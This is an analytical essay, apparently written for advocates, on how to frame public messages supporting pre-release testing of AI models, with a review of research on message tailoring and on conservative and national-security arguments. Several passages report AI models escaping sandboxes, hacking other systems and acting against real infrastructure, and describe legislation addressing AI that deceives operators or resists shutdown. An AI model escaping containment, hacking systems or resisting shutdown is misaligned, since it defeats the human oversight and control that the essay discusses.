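| Care | A dangerous AI model could hurt people who never chose to use it. Independent testers should look for the danger before any family has to live with it. |
| Fairness | Drug companies have to test their products before they sell them. AI companies should not get to keep the profits while everyone else carries the risk. |
| Loyalty | Americans look out for one another. A company that builds powerful AI here owes it to its fellow citizens to let independent testers examine it first. |
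| Authority | A builder can't open a bridge until an inspector approves it. AI companies should answer to the law too, and no executive should stand above it. |
| Sanctity | Human life is sacred, and no company has the right to gamble with it. Independent testers should examine a powerful AI model before anyone releases it. |

The versions differ only in the reason they give for supporting the rule. Each has to describe the same models, the same testers and the same ban on release if a model fails, and each has to make the same factual claims. If the writer tells churchgoers that catastrophe is likely and engineers that it is merely possible, at least one audience is getting a false account of the evidence.

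Some of these versions are harder to write honestly than others. Feinberg and Willer could show their readers real garbage and dirty water, but an AI model isn't dirty. A writer who called it a contaminant would be provoking disgust that the facts don't justify. The sanctity version above appeals to the sacredness of life instead, which makes it close to an appeal to care. How well the authority version works may depend on who is in power, because a Democrat who distrusts the Trump administration may not want it choosing the inspectors.

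Appeals to loyalty carry a different risk, because a writer could easily turn "we owe this to our fellow citizens" into "America must beat China". That might please the same readers but lead them to oppose the rule. A simple check is to tell people who liked the loyalty version that testing could delay an American model by three months. If most of them turn against the rule, the message had not won their support for testing.

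## Whether a matched message beats one good message for everyone

A campaign that matches messages to audiences has to write several, test each one and work out who should get which. Moral reframing has a mixed record. Even when a reframed message persuades conservatives, the extra work may not be justified, because one good message for everyone might persuade them just as well.

### The gain from tailoring

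The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each group gets its best message, minus the average effect of the best single message:

gain = average of (each group's best effect) − best of (each message's average effect)

Suppose an audience is half conservative and half liberal. In this invented example, message X raises support for a testing law by 4 points among conservatives and 2 among liberals, while message Y raises it by 3 points among conservatives and 4 among liberals.

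| Strategy | Conservatives | Liberals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to everyone | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Y to everyone | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| X to conservatives, Y to liberals | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| The same, but 20% get the wrong message | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Perfect matching beats sending Y to everyone by 0.5 percentage points, or 5,000 extra supporters for every million people reached. If 20% of each group get the message meant for the other group, the gain falls to 0.2 points. If a third do, the gain disappears, and with more errors than that, sending everyone Y works better.

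Tailoring helps only if different messages work best in different groups. If message X works twice as well on conservatives as on liberals, but message Y works better than X on both groups, then Y is the better message for both and tailoring adds nothing. So finding that a message works better on one party doesn't show that tailoring helps.

### Why the gain is hard to measure

Detecting a difference in a message's effect between two groups takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Splitting a sample into two equal groups leaves half as many people to estimate each group's effect, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. If the difference between the groups were only half the average effect, detecting it would take sixteen times as many people.

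In the example above, the choice between X and Y for conservatives depends on a difference of one point. Detecting that difference with a yes-or-no question would take about 78,000 conservatives. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses a price of $2.50 a person for ad testing in its calculations. At that price, the test would cost nearly $200,000. A campaign can test fewer people by asking for their views both before and after they see the message. It can also use whichever message scored higher, without waiting to be sure.

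But the winner of a test usually looks better than it is. A message's score is its true effect plus luck, and the top scorer probably had some good luck, so it tends to do worse on a retest. If luck varies from message to message as much as the true effects do, a message that beat the average by 3 points should beat it by only about 1.5 the next time.

Tailoring makes this problem worse because a campaign has to pick the best message for each group from a smaller sample. If messages X and Y worked equally well on everyone, a test would still produce different winners for conservatives and liberals half the time, and tailoring would appear to help when it didn't.

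### Finding a better message for everyone

Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much political ads differ in persuasiveness after accounting for chance. They analyzed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video ads on more than 500,000 people during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive included every suitable experiment by one testing company, so campaigns could not leave out those with poor results.

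The average ad moved people's voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points in congressional and other lower races and 0.8 in the presidential race. The ads' true effects had a standard deviation of about half the average, so ads 50% more persuasive than average are common. A campaign can therefore gain a lot by choosing its single message well, even if it knows nothing about its audience.

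Hewitt and colleagues found that theory was little help in choosing ads. They checked whether features such as tone, emotion, new facts and the type of speaker predicted an ad's success. Of 39 comparisons across the three sets of elections, only one gave a significant result in the same direction every time it was made. They concluded that campaigns should test their ads, and their simulations suggested spending more than 10% of a media budget on testing.

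The ads also differed in strength by similar amounts when the researchers looked at each party separately. We can't tell from this whether the same ads worked best in both parties, which a campaign would need to know before tailoring its messages. All the ads supported Democrats, so they are an imperfect guide to messages about a law that both parties might accept.

### One trait was enough

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested tailoring directly in a 2023 paper. They chose ads with one sample and tested them on another to guard against picking ads that had done well only by chance, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads about a policy or saw only basic information about it. The policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and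 universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw the basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or an ad that a computer model had picked for someone like them. The model used one to four personal characteristics, such as party, age and moral values.

Targeting ads by a single characteristic was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best ad, and using more characteristics added nothing. This helps campaigns that want to tailor their messages, because a person's party is much easier to find out than their moral values or audience segment.

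The 70% figure probably overstates what a campaign about AI could expect. The advantage differed a lot between the two issues. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even randomly chosen ads changed opinions on basic income, whereas only targeted ads clearly did on immigration. When the best single ad achieves little, a modest improvement can look large as a percentage. Immigration has also divided the parties for years, while majorities of both want more regulation of AI, so a testing law may have more in common with basic income.

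MIT News also reports a smaller benefit in another experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, noted that a company selling widgets can see who buys one and adjust its ads, but political campaigns rarely get such clear feedback.

### Messages written by language models

Language models removed one obstacle to tailoring, the cost of writing a separate message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 people, using messages of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on four political issues. Some people read a message based on one to nine of their own characteristics. Others read one based on characteristics they didn't have, or one that GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader. The table shows how far each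 kind of message moved opinion, in points, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Untailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The untailored message did best on average, though its lead over the correctly tailored one could be due to chance. It clearly beat the wrongly tailored message, which was half as effective. As in Tappin and colleagues' experiment, tailoring to one characteristic worked about as well as tailoring to many. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that GPT-4's messages may have reflected inaccurate or stereotyped ideas of what different groups believe.

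Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on how far teachers should bring their politics into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view using a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of conversation. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

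Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so their result is strong evidence against a large gain from this kind of tailoring. They would probably have missed a half-point gain like the one in the worked example.

Later research hasn't found a large gain from personalization either, although models newer than GPT-4 might understand their readers better. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalizing a chatbot's arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one study, and wrongly personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both.

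Some researchers do report a consistent advantage from matching. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) matched political ads to people's personalities and found small benefits across four studies. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit. But the 2024 paper relied on people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was, and an ad can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. Using the same data, Stafford found in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the choice of ad mattered far more than whether it matched the reader.

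### Tests outside surveys

*The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring*, by Metson, tested emails in a real petition campaign in Britain. Working with a pressure group, Metson randomly assigned the 9,293 people on its mailing list to receive no email, an untailored email, a tailored email, or a tailored email labelled as tailored. All three emails produced signatures. The unlabelled tailored email did no better than the untailored one, but the labelled one did substantially better.

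Metson suggests the label showed people that the group was listening to them. If so, the benefit came from their relationship with the group rather than a better argument. The people on the list had presumably already shown some interest in the group, so strangers might find the same label unsettling.

Survey experiments also guarantee that people see the message. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. A single openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved it by 21 points.

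Forty percent of the people with the persuasive chatbot never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage it. The study shows how much an effect can shrink when people choose what to read and talk about, though it did not test tailoring. A campaign could gain more by getting an untailored leaflet to twice as many people than by spending a month perfecting one for libertarians.

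### The climate megastudy

Many experiments on climate messages are hard to compare because each used its own wording, sample and questions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages side by side on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 points, and their effects varied little by party. None of the messages increased donations to environmental causes.

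According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, only 12 of 90 tests found a significant difference between the parties. The paper's abstract does not give this count, so it is somewhat uncertain. Chance alone would produce about four or five significant results in 90 tests at the usual 5% threshold. Twelve is more than that, but the tests used the same people and related questions, so a few chance differences could each produce several significant results.

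Some messages probably work somewhat better on one party than the other. But as in the worked example, tailoring would help only if the parties had different best messages, and a count of significant differences doesn't show whether they do.

According to the same summary, a purity message raised concern about climate change more than any other. Feinberg and Willer had used purity to reach conservatives, so a message designed for one audience may be a good message for everyone. People's existing concern predicted their response more consistently than party did, with 26 of 90 tests significant, and people who were already concerned responded more strongly. A campaign that wanted to divide its audience might learn more by asking how worried people are than how they vote.

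*How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that the researchers started with different hopes. The earth scientist Jane Willenbring wanted to learn how to tailor her climate messages to specific audiences, while the social scientists Robb Willer and Neil Malhotra wanted a list of methods that would work at scale. The results suit the second aim better. Even the best message moved people by only a few points, and Voelkel compared it to a session of physical therapy, which has to be repeated to do lasting good.

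### Which AI messages people choose

People may respond differently to messages about AI than to messages about climate change, which is an old and bitter dispute. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe).

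Trippenbach and colleagues used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A message gets a high score if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was last or second-to-last in most groups. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and inequality messages did best with people aged 25 to 34.

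These differences aren't enough to justify tailoring. Even if a theme is more popular with Trump voters than with other people, Trump voters may still prefer the jobs theme. Weapons would have to be their top theme to justify a separate message for them, and Trippenbach and colleagues don't say that it was.

The method also measures which messages people say they like, not which ones persuade them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of people prefer a message about jobs to one about losing control of AI. The jobs message might raise support for a testing law by only 1 point, because everyone has heard it before, while the control message raises it by 4 points.

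These scores are also relative. Every question has one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people. The test therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". The test also counted weapons of mass destruction separately from existential risk, although AI that helps someone kill millions of people is a catastrophic AI risk too. People seem to have found that danger easier to take seriously than extinction in general.

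Jobs messages have a weakness that the scores don't show. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own risk of losing one to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign for a testing law would have to persuade them that the government should act and explain what testing for dangerous abilities has to do with their jobs.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined randomized survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But the experiments measured support for a party rather than for rules on AI, and the published results don't separate Democratic viewers from Republican ones. Such videos could help Democrats while making AI a more partisan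 issue.

### One argument for four groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to find a single argument that would work with both conservatives and liberals. In July and August 2026, the firm held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The summary omits who paid for the research and how many people took part.

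Engagious found that one sequence worked with all four groups:

1. Problems that people already see, including job losses, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an AI model behaved dangerously.
3. Catastrophes that could follow, whether people cause them with AI or AI causes them by itself.
4. Specific rules, such as government testing, mandatory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

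The second step addressed the first script's failure to persuade conservatives. To make catastrophe seem plausible, that script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which only liberals found fairly convincing. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and hacked others, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had dismissed the danger as speculation now took it seriously.

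This is a useful lead for anyone writing about catastrophic AI risk, but the incident may not account for all of the improvement. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. Focus group participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the others. A survey experiment could give half of a large sample the executives' warnings and the other half the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

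The script's opponents may also have been too easy to beat. Engagious tested an optimistic case for AI that promised great advances in health, food and the economy, and participants didn't believe much of it. A real opponent of the testing law would probably talk about China instead, and some of the conservative men already worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself.

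Even in the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. A campaign that only wants a testing law might win support by describing the law clearly, and keep its arguments about catastrophe for people who need a reason to make the issue a priority. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", while some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. A campaign could address both concerns in the same leaflet by naming the tests a model must pass and the penalty for releasing one that fails. Engagious did not compare its shared script with scripts written for each group, so its research can't show whether separate versions would have done better.

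## Making the case to conservatives and right-wing populists

A campaign that writes a separate message for conservatives has to decide which conservatives it means. Americans on the right make at least four different arguments about AI:

- *Populists* say that large technology firms have too much power over ordinary people. The best known are Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*.
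- *Family conservatives* want to protect children and home life from chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, has polled voters repeatedly on the subject.
- *Defenders of state authority* want states to stay free to write their own AI laws.
- The *tech right*, mostly investors and company founders, wants to build AI quickly under light rules. Its leading voices include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump made his "AI & Crypto Czar".

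One person can make several of these arguments, and Hawley makes the first three. Populists and the tech right are competing for Trump's support. In September 2025, Hawley attacked Silicon Valley at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. Later that day, just down the street, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Trump, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

### The tech right's case

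Andreessen has called AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever created and said developing it is a moral obligation to our children. Sacks wants the United States to help its companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". Both statements appear in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 survey report by Toscano and Stone.

According to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, the tech right argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies from new competitors and helps China, and that one federal law should therefore replace the various state laws. If AI does speed up medicine and economic growth, people lose out with every month of delay, and those who want a testing law need to explain why the danger justifies it. Populists mostly answer the tech right by asking who will get the abundance.

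### From a worker, a child or a town to a rule

Hawley built his 2025 conference speech around the worker. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man.
2. Technology leaders believe in transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind. Their ideal future has no place for people who live by physical labor.
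3. Smartphones and social media have already moved power from the public to a few companies.
4. AI will put millions of people out of work, starting with 3.5 million truckers, and make those companies more powerful still.
5. The government should therefore keep most jobs for humans, make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and inspect the most advanced AI systems.

The second step is the easiest to attack. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! mocked Hawley for treating AI as mostly a "transhumanist plot". But the argument works without that step, since a company can put a trucker out of work without having transhumanist goals. A campaign for a testing law could start from the third step and say that a few executives are making decisions for everyone else.

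Hawley also called protecting children the "lodestar" for AI rules. He said that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager's suicide. The argument is that a parent can't supervise every conversation and the company chose to release the product, so the company should have to meet safety standards and perhaps check users' ages. According to Reason (2025), Hawley's AI LEAD Act would give AI companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people.

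The town's version is about electricity bills. In February 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed making data centers supply their own power so that households don't pay for it. After heavy Republican losses in November, Hawley went further and called for a temporary national halt to building data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

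Two Republican senators lost in November despite siding with local communities. Roger Marshall of Kansas had backed local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio had proposed that technology companies pay for their own power. Gage warns that it was a wave year for Democrats, so it is hard to isolate any single cause.

The arguments about children and towns mostly address present harms. A company could keep children off its chatbot, build its own power plant and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Anyone who uses these arguments to support a testing law also has to explain why models should be tested for such dangers.

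### Where populists reach catastrophic risk

Hawley's 2025 speech comes close to describing one kind of catastrophic AI risk, an irreversible seizure of power. He warned of a new caste system in which a small elite rules everyone else. Populists can easily come to share this fear because it concerns people they already distrust.

Loss of control is a harder fit, because it requires executives to be too weak to control their own machines. Hawley did not mention it in the speech, and he wanted inspections so that the public could learn what the "tech titans" planned to build. Bannon's contempt for these executives may offer a better way to raise the risk. In Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), a transcript from his show, he called them incompetent outside a narrow area of technology and said he wouldn't trust them to do anything. He was talking about the economy, but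 people who think AI's builders are incompetent have a reason to expect accidents.

Less than four weeks after the speech, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. The bill covers loss of control in detail, including AI systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down. Developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and other material on request. A developer who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

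Reason described this as testing and approval before deployment, but the bill gives the department no explicit power to reject a model that tests badly. A company that joined the program and gave the department what it asked for could still release a model that had failed every test. The program would report the danger to Congress and propose further rules, but those rules might come too late for that model.

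Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked for a stronger rule in May 2026, with mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous AI systems before deployment. In a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First, they compared such systems to nuclear technology and aviation. They warned that AI could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure, and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. This is the clearest populist case for a testing law, because the complaint about elites and the warning about catastrophe both support requiring tests before deployment.

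It has not become the administration's policy. About two weeks later, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models 30 days before release, but American Compass, a conservative think tank, noted that the review was voluntary. Hours after the signing, Hawley told an audience near the White House that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

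### Products or immigrants

In the autumn of 2026, two opponents of the AI companies offered conservatives very different ways to think about *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Both were responding to incidents like the escape of OpenAI's model from its sandbox.

At a debate in Dallas, Bannon's ally Joe Allen called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" who had already "broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith, 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). He also compared a data center to a mosque that its neighbors don't want (Gizmodo, *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*). The audience seemed to shift toward his view, but Gizmodo judged this only by applause.

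Three weeks later, Hawley told a Senate hearing that AI agents are products. If a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, he said, the people who made it should be responsible. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents.

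Allen's comparison makes loss of control vivid to people who worry about the border. But it also appeals to hostility toward Muslims and immigrants, and it misrepresents the danger, because these agents were built by American companies, not smuggled into the country. Hawley's comparison keeps attention on the builder and leads directly to a rule that courts know how to apply.

However, liability also falls short when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but because the company can't lose more than it is worth, its expected loss is only $500 million, a hundredth of that. Criminal penalties might add some deterrence, but conservatives who accept Hawley's argument about products still have a reason to want tests before release.

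### The states' rights argument

*Preemption* is a federal rule that stops states from passing or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted it down. Hawley told his conference audience that the ban could have voided state laws on pornography and children's online safety. He accused its conservative supporters of attacking federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, to benefit large technology companies.

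Part of his argument is that Congress had not yet passed its own rules, so blocking the states would leave companies with hardly any. Republican-governed states had already acted. Matsui (2025), a letter from a Democratic member of Congress, cites a Utah law that requires some businesses to disclose their use of AI, with later provisions on mental health chatbots, and a Tennessee law on people's voices and likenesses.

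The tech right replies that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered Sacks and another official to propose a single "minimally burdensome" national framework. Lawyers also disagree about whether states produce a confusing patchwork or useful experiments. Stanford Law School's *Pillar 2* (2026) announced an April 2026 debate on that question.

Conservatives who defend Utah's law on the principle of state authority must also defend California's, which covers the most advanced AI models. That authority also works better against some harms than others. Utah can punish a company whose chatbot harms a child in Utah, but it can't do much about a model that escapes from a data center in another state.

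*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws. Among conservatives, someone who signed the Humans First letter might accept that exchange, but a firm believer in state authority might not. A campaign should find out which view its audience holds before it praises the bill.

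### What the Institute for Family Studies found

Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, using a national sample and extra samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Large majorities supported the populists' proposals. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

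In the same survey, 70% of voters supported major fines or penalties when an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% when it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% when it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters in the six states tended to be at least as supportive. Campaigners who start with child safety may therefore not need a separate argument to extend liability to much larger dangers, though the question covered only penalties after a harm, not testing a model beforehand.

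Toscano and Stone then showed voters statements from five public figures without naming them.

| Speaker | Main point of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
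| David Sacks | America should cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Institute promoted this as evidence that voters prefer Leo and Hawley to Andreessen. Voters did agree with Leo and Hawley more often, but the statements differ in too many ways to show why. Leo asks developers to behave morally, which even Andreessen might accept. Hawley accuses AI of undermining America, and fewer than half of voters agreed with him. The 16-point difference between Leo and Hawley could be entirely because Leo's claim is milder.

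The test hid the speakers' names, so it can't show whether Hawley would be a good messenger. It measured agreement, with no comparison group to show whether any statement changed people's minds. The published percentages combine voters of all parties, and none of the five statements warned of catastrophic AI risk.

The survey's other test was a real experiment. Each respondent considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centers' power supply. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Toscano and Stone scored each combination as follows:

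net effect = % more likely to support the candidate − % less likely

Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican-leaning voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption. But in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, supporting it hurt Republican candidates among these voters, while in blue states it helped them.

Random assignment makes this comparison fairer than the one between quotations. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking those answers "with a grain of salt". They also divided the country into red, purple and blue states only after noticing that Republicans in their six states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Patterns that researchers find this way often fail to replicate.

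The groups were also small. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three kinds of state make 36 combinations, with about 170 people in each on average. A net effect based on 170 people has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

The Institute was not a neutral sponsor. It had publicly warned against preemption, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Toscano among the signers of the Humans First letter. Toscano and Stone disclose the warnings and say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could. Their conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes is still too strong, given what they found among Republicans in blue states.

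### Objections from the right, and replies

Many conservatives who worry about AI also worry about government. Independent Women (2026), a conservative group, praised Trump for rejecting the "fear-driven approach" of the Biden administration. Such critics could object to much in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. It would let federal officials, including those serving the next Democratic president, demand a company's code, and would direct them to consider nationalization among the options for managing artificial superintelligence.

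Populists can reply that executives already hold this kind of power and that nobody elected them. The bill also limits the officials. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would need a vote of Congress to change which systems are covered. Hawley's liability bill relies on courts instead of a new agency, which may suit people who distrust bureaucrats.

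Some on the right suspect that AI safety helps the other party. At the Dallas debate, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale called some of the rhetoric against AI and surveillance a "psyop from the left". The 2026 elections may have fed that suspicion. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a group whose network supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it supported won and the Republicans mostly lost, so a conservative could conclude that the money had helped Democrats, whatever the donors intended. Bannon counters that the technology executives are unreliable allies themselves. In remarks quoted in AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, he predicted that they would be the first to abandon Trump in a hard midterm fight.

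Others fear slower growth. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues stressed competition with China at his hearing. Populists respond partly by using a different measure of success. Bannon calls himself a capitalist but describes the administration's alliance with technology firms as "crony capitalism", and Hawley criticizes people who judge a policy by its effect on a stock. Neither response shows that rules would do little economic harm. Someone who cares mostly about growth might accept a testing law that delayed a few models by a few months, but a national halt to data center construction would cost the economy far more.

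The tech right also argues that rules protect large companies, which can afford the lawyers. Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations addresses much of this objection by leaving out start-ups that train small models. But their definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, so a five-person company that adapted a giant open model to read medical scans might have to join the same program as OpenAI. Supporters could remove most of that burden by exempting small companies whose changes don't add dangerous abilities, though someone would still have to decide which changes qualify.

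## Presenting AI danger as a national-security problem

Some people who warn about AI describe it as a danger to the country, trying to use Republicans' concern about China instead of arguing against it. This may reach voters who care about national security but have never thought much about AI. It may also convince them that America should build AI faster.

### Four threats to the country

The simplest warning is about weapons. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI tools can guide someone untrained in biology through engineering a dangerous virus. People can find this frightening without believing that a machine could have goals of its own. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others.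 Messages about weapons also appealed to Trump voters in the Seismic Foundation's test.

Other warnings describe a foreign attacker who might build AI or steal an American model. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades. Warnings can't raise that figure much, but they could connect the threat to a specific rule. Fear of theft mainly supports rules on securing models, because a company with strong security can still release a dangerous model.

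An AI system that escapes its operators would threaten the country no matter who built it. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which advanced models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. They also cite a report that a leading Chinese model had escaped. That report makes the warning more persuasive because it makes loss of control look like a problem China shares.

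McGuire argues that if the United States keeps its chips, chipmaking equipment and models away from China, its lead will grow, and that a longer lead leaves room for safety rules at home. Hawks and safety campaigners can both support this policy. But export controls don't make companies spend the extra time on safety, and they could make China less willing to cooperate.

The argument also depends on the United States being ahead in AI, which few Americans believe. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 17%. A campaigner who tells these voters that America has time to be careful will first have to persuade them that it is ahead.

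### Why the same concern supports speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment means making AI do what people intend.) Politicians use the same reasoning against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said that to beat China, the US should out-innovate it and not "saddle" developers with European-style rules.

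Both sides want a strong country, so a speaker who only appeals to national strength hasn't given listeners a reason to choose caution. They also need to accept several other premises:

| Question | Caution requires | Speed requires |
|---|---|---|
| Could the builder lose control? | Yes, and the damage would be enormous | It is unlikely, or the damage would be limited |
| Would slowing down make this less likely? | Yes, by a meaningful amount | Not much, since a rival would take the same risks |
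| What would a rival do with a lead? | Too little harm to justify the risk of racing | Gain lasting power over the United States |

The disagreement can be written as a comparison. Slowing down is the better choice for the country if:

fall in the chance of losing control × harm from losing control > rise in the chance that a rival dominates × harm from its dominance

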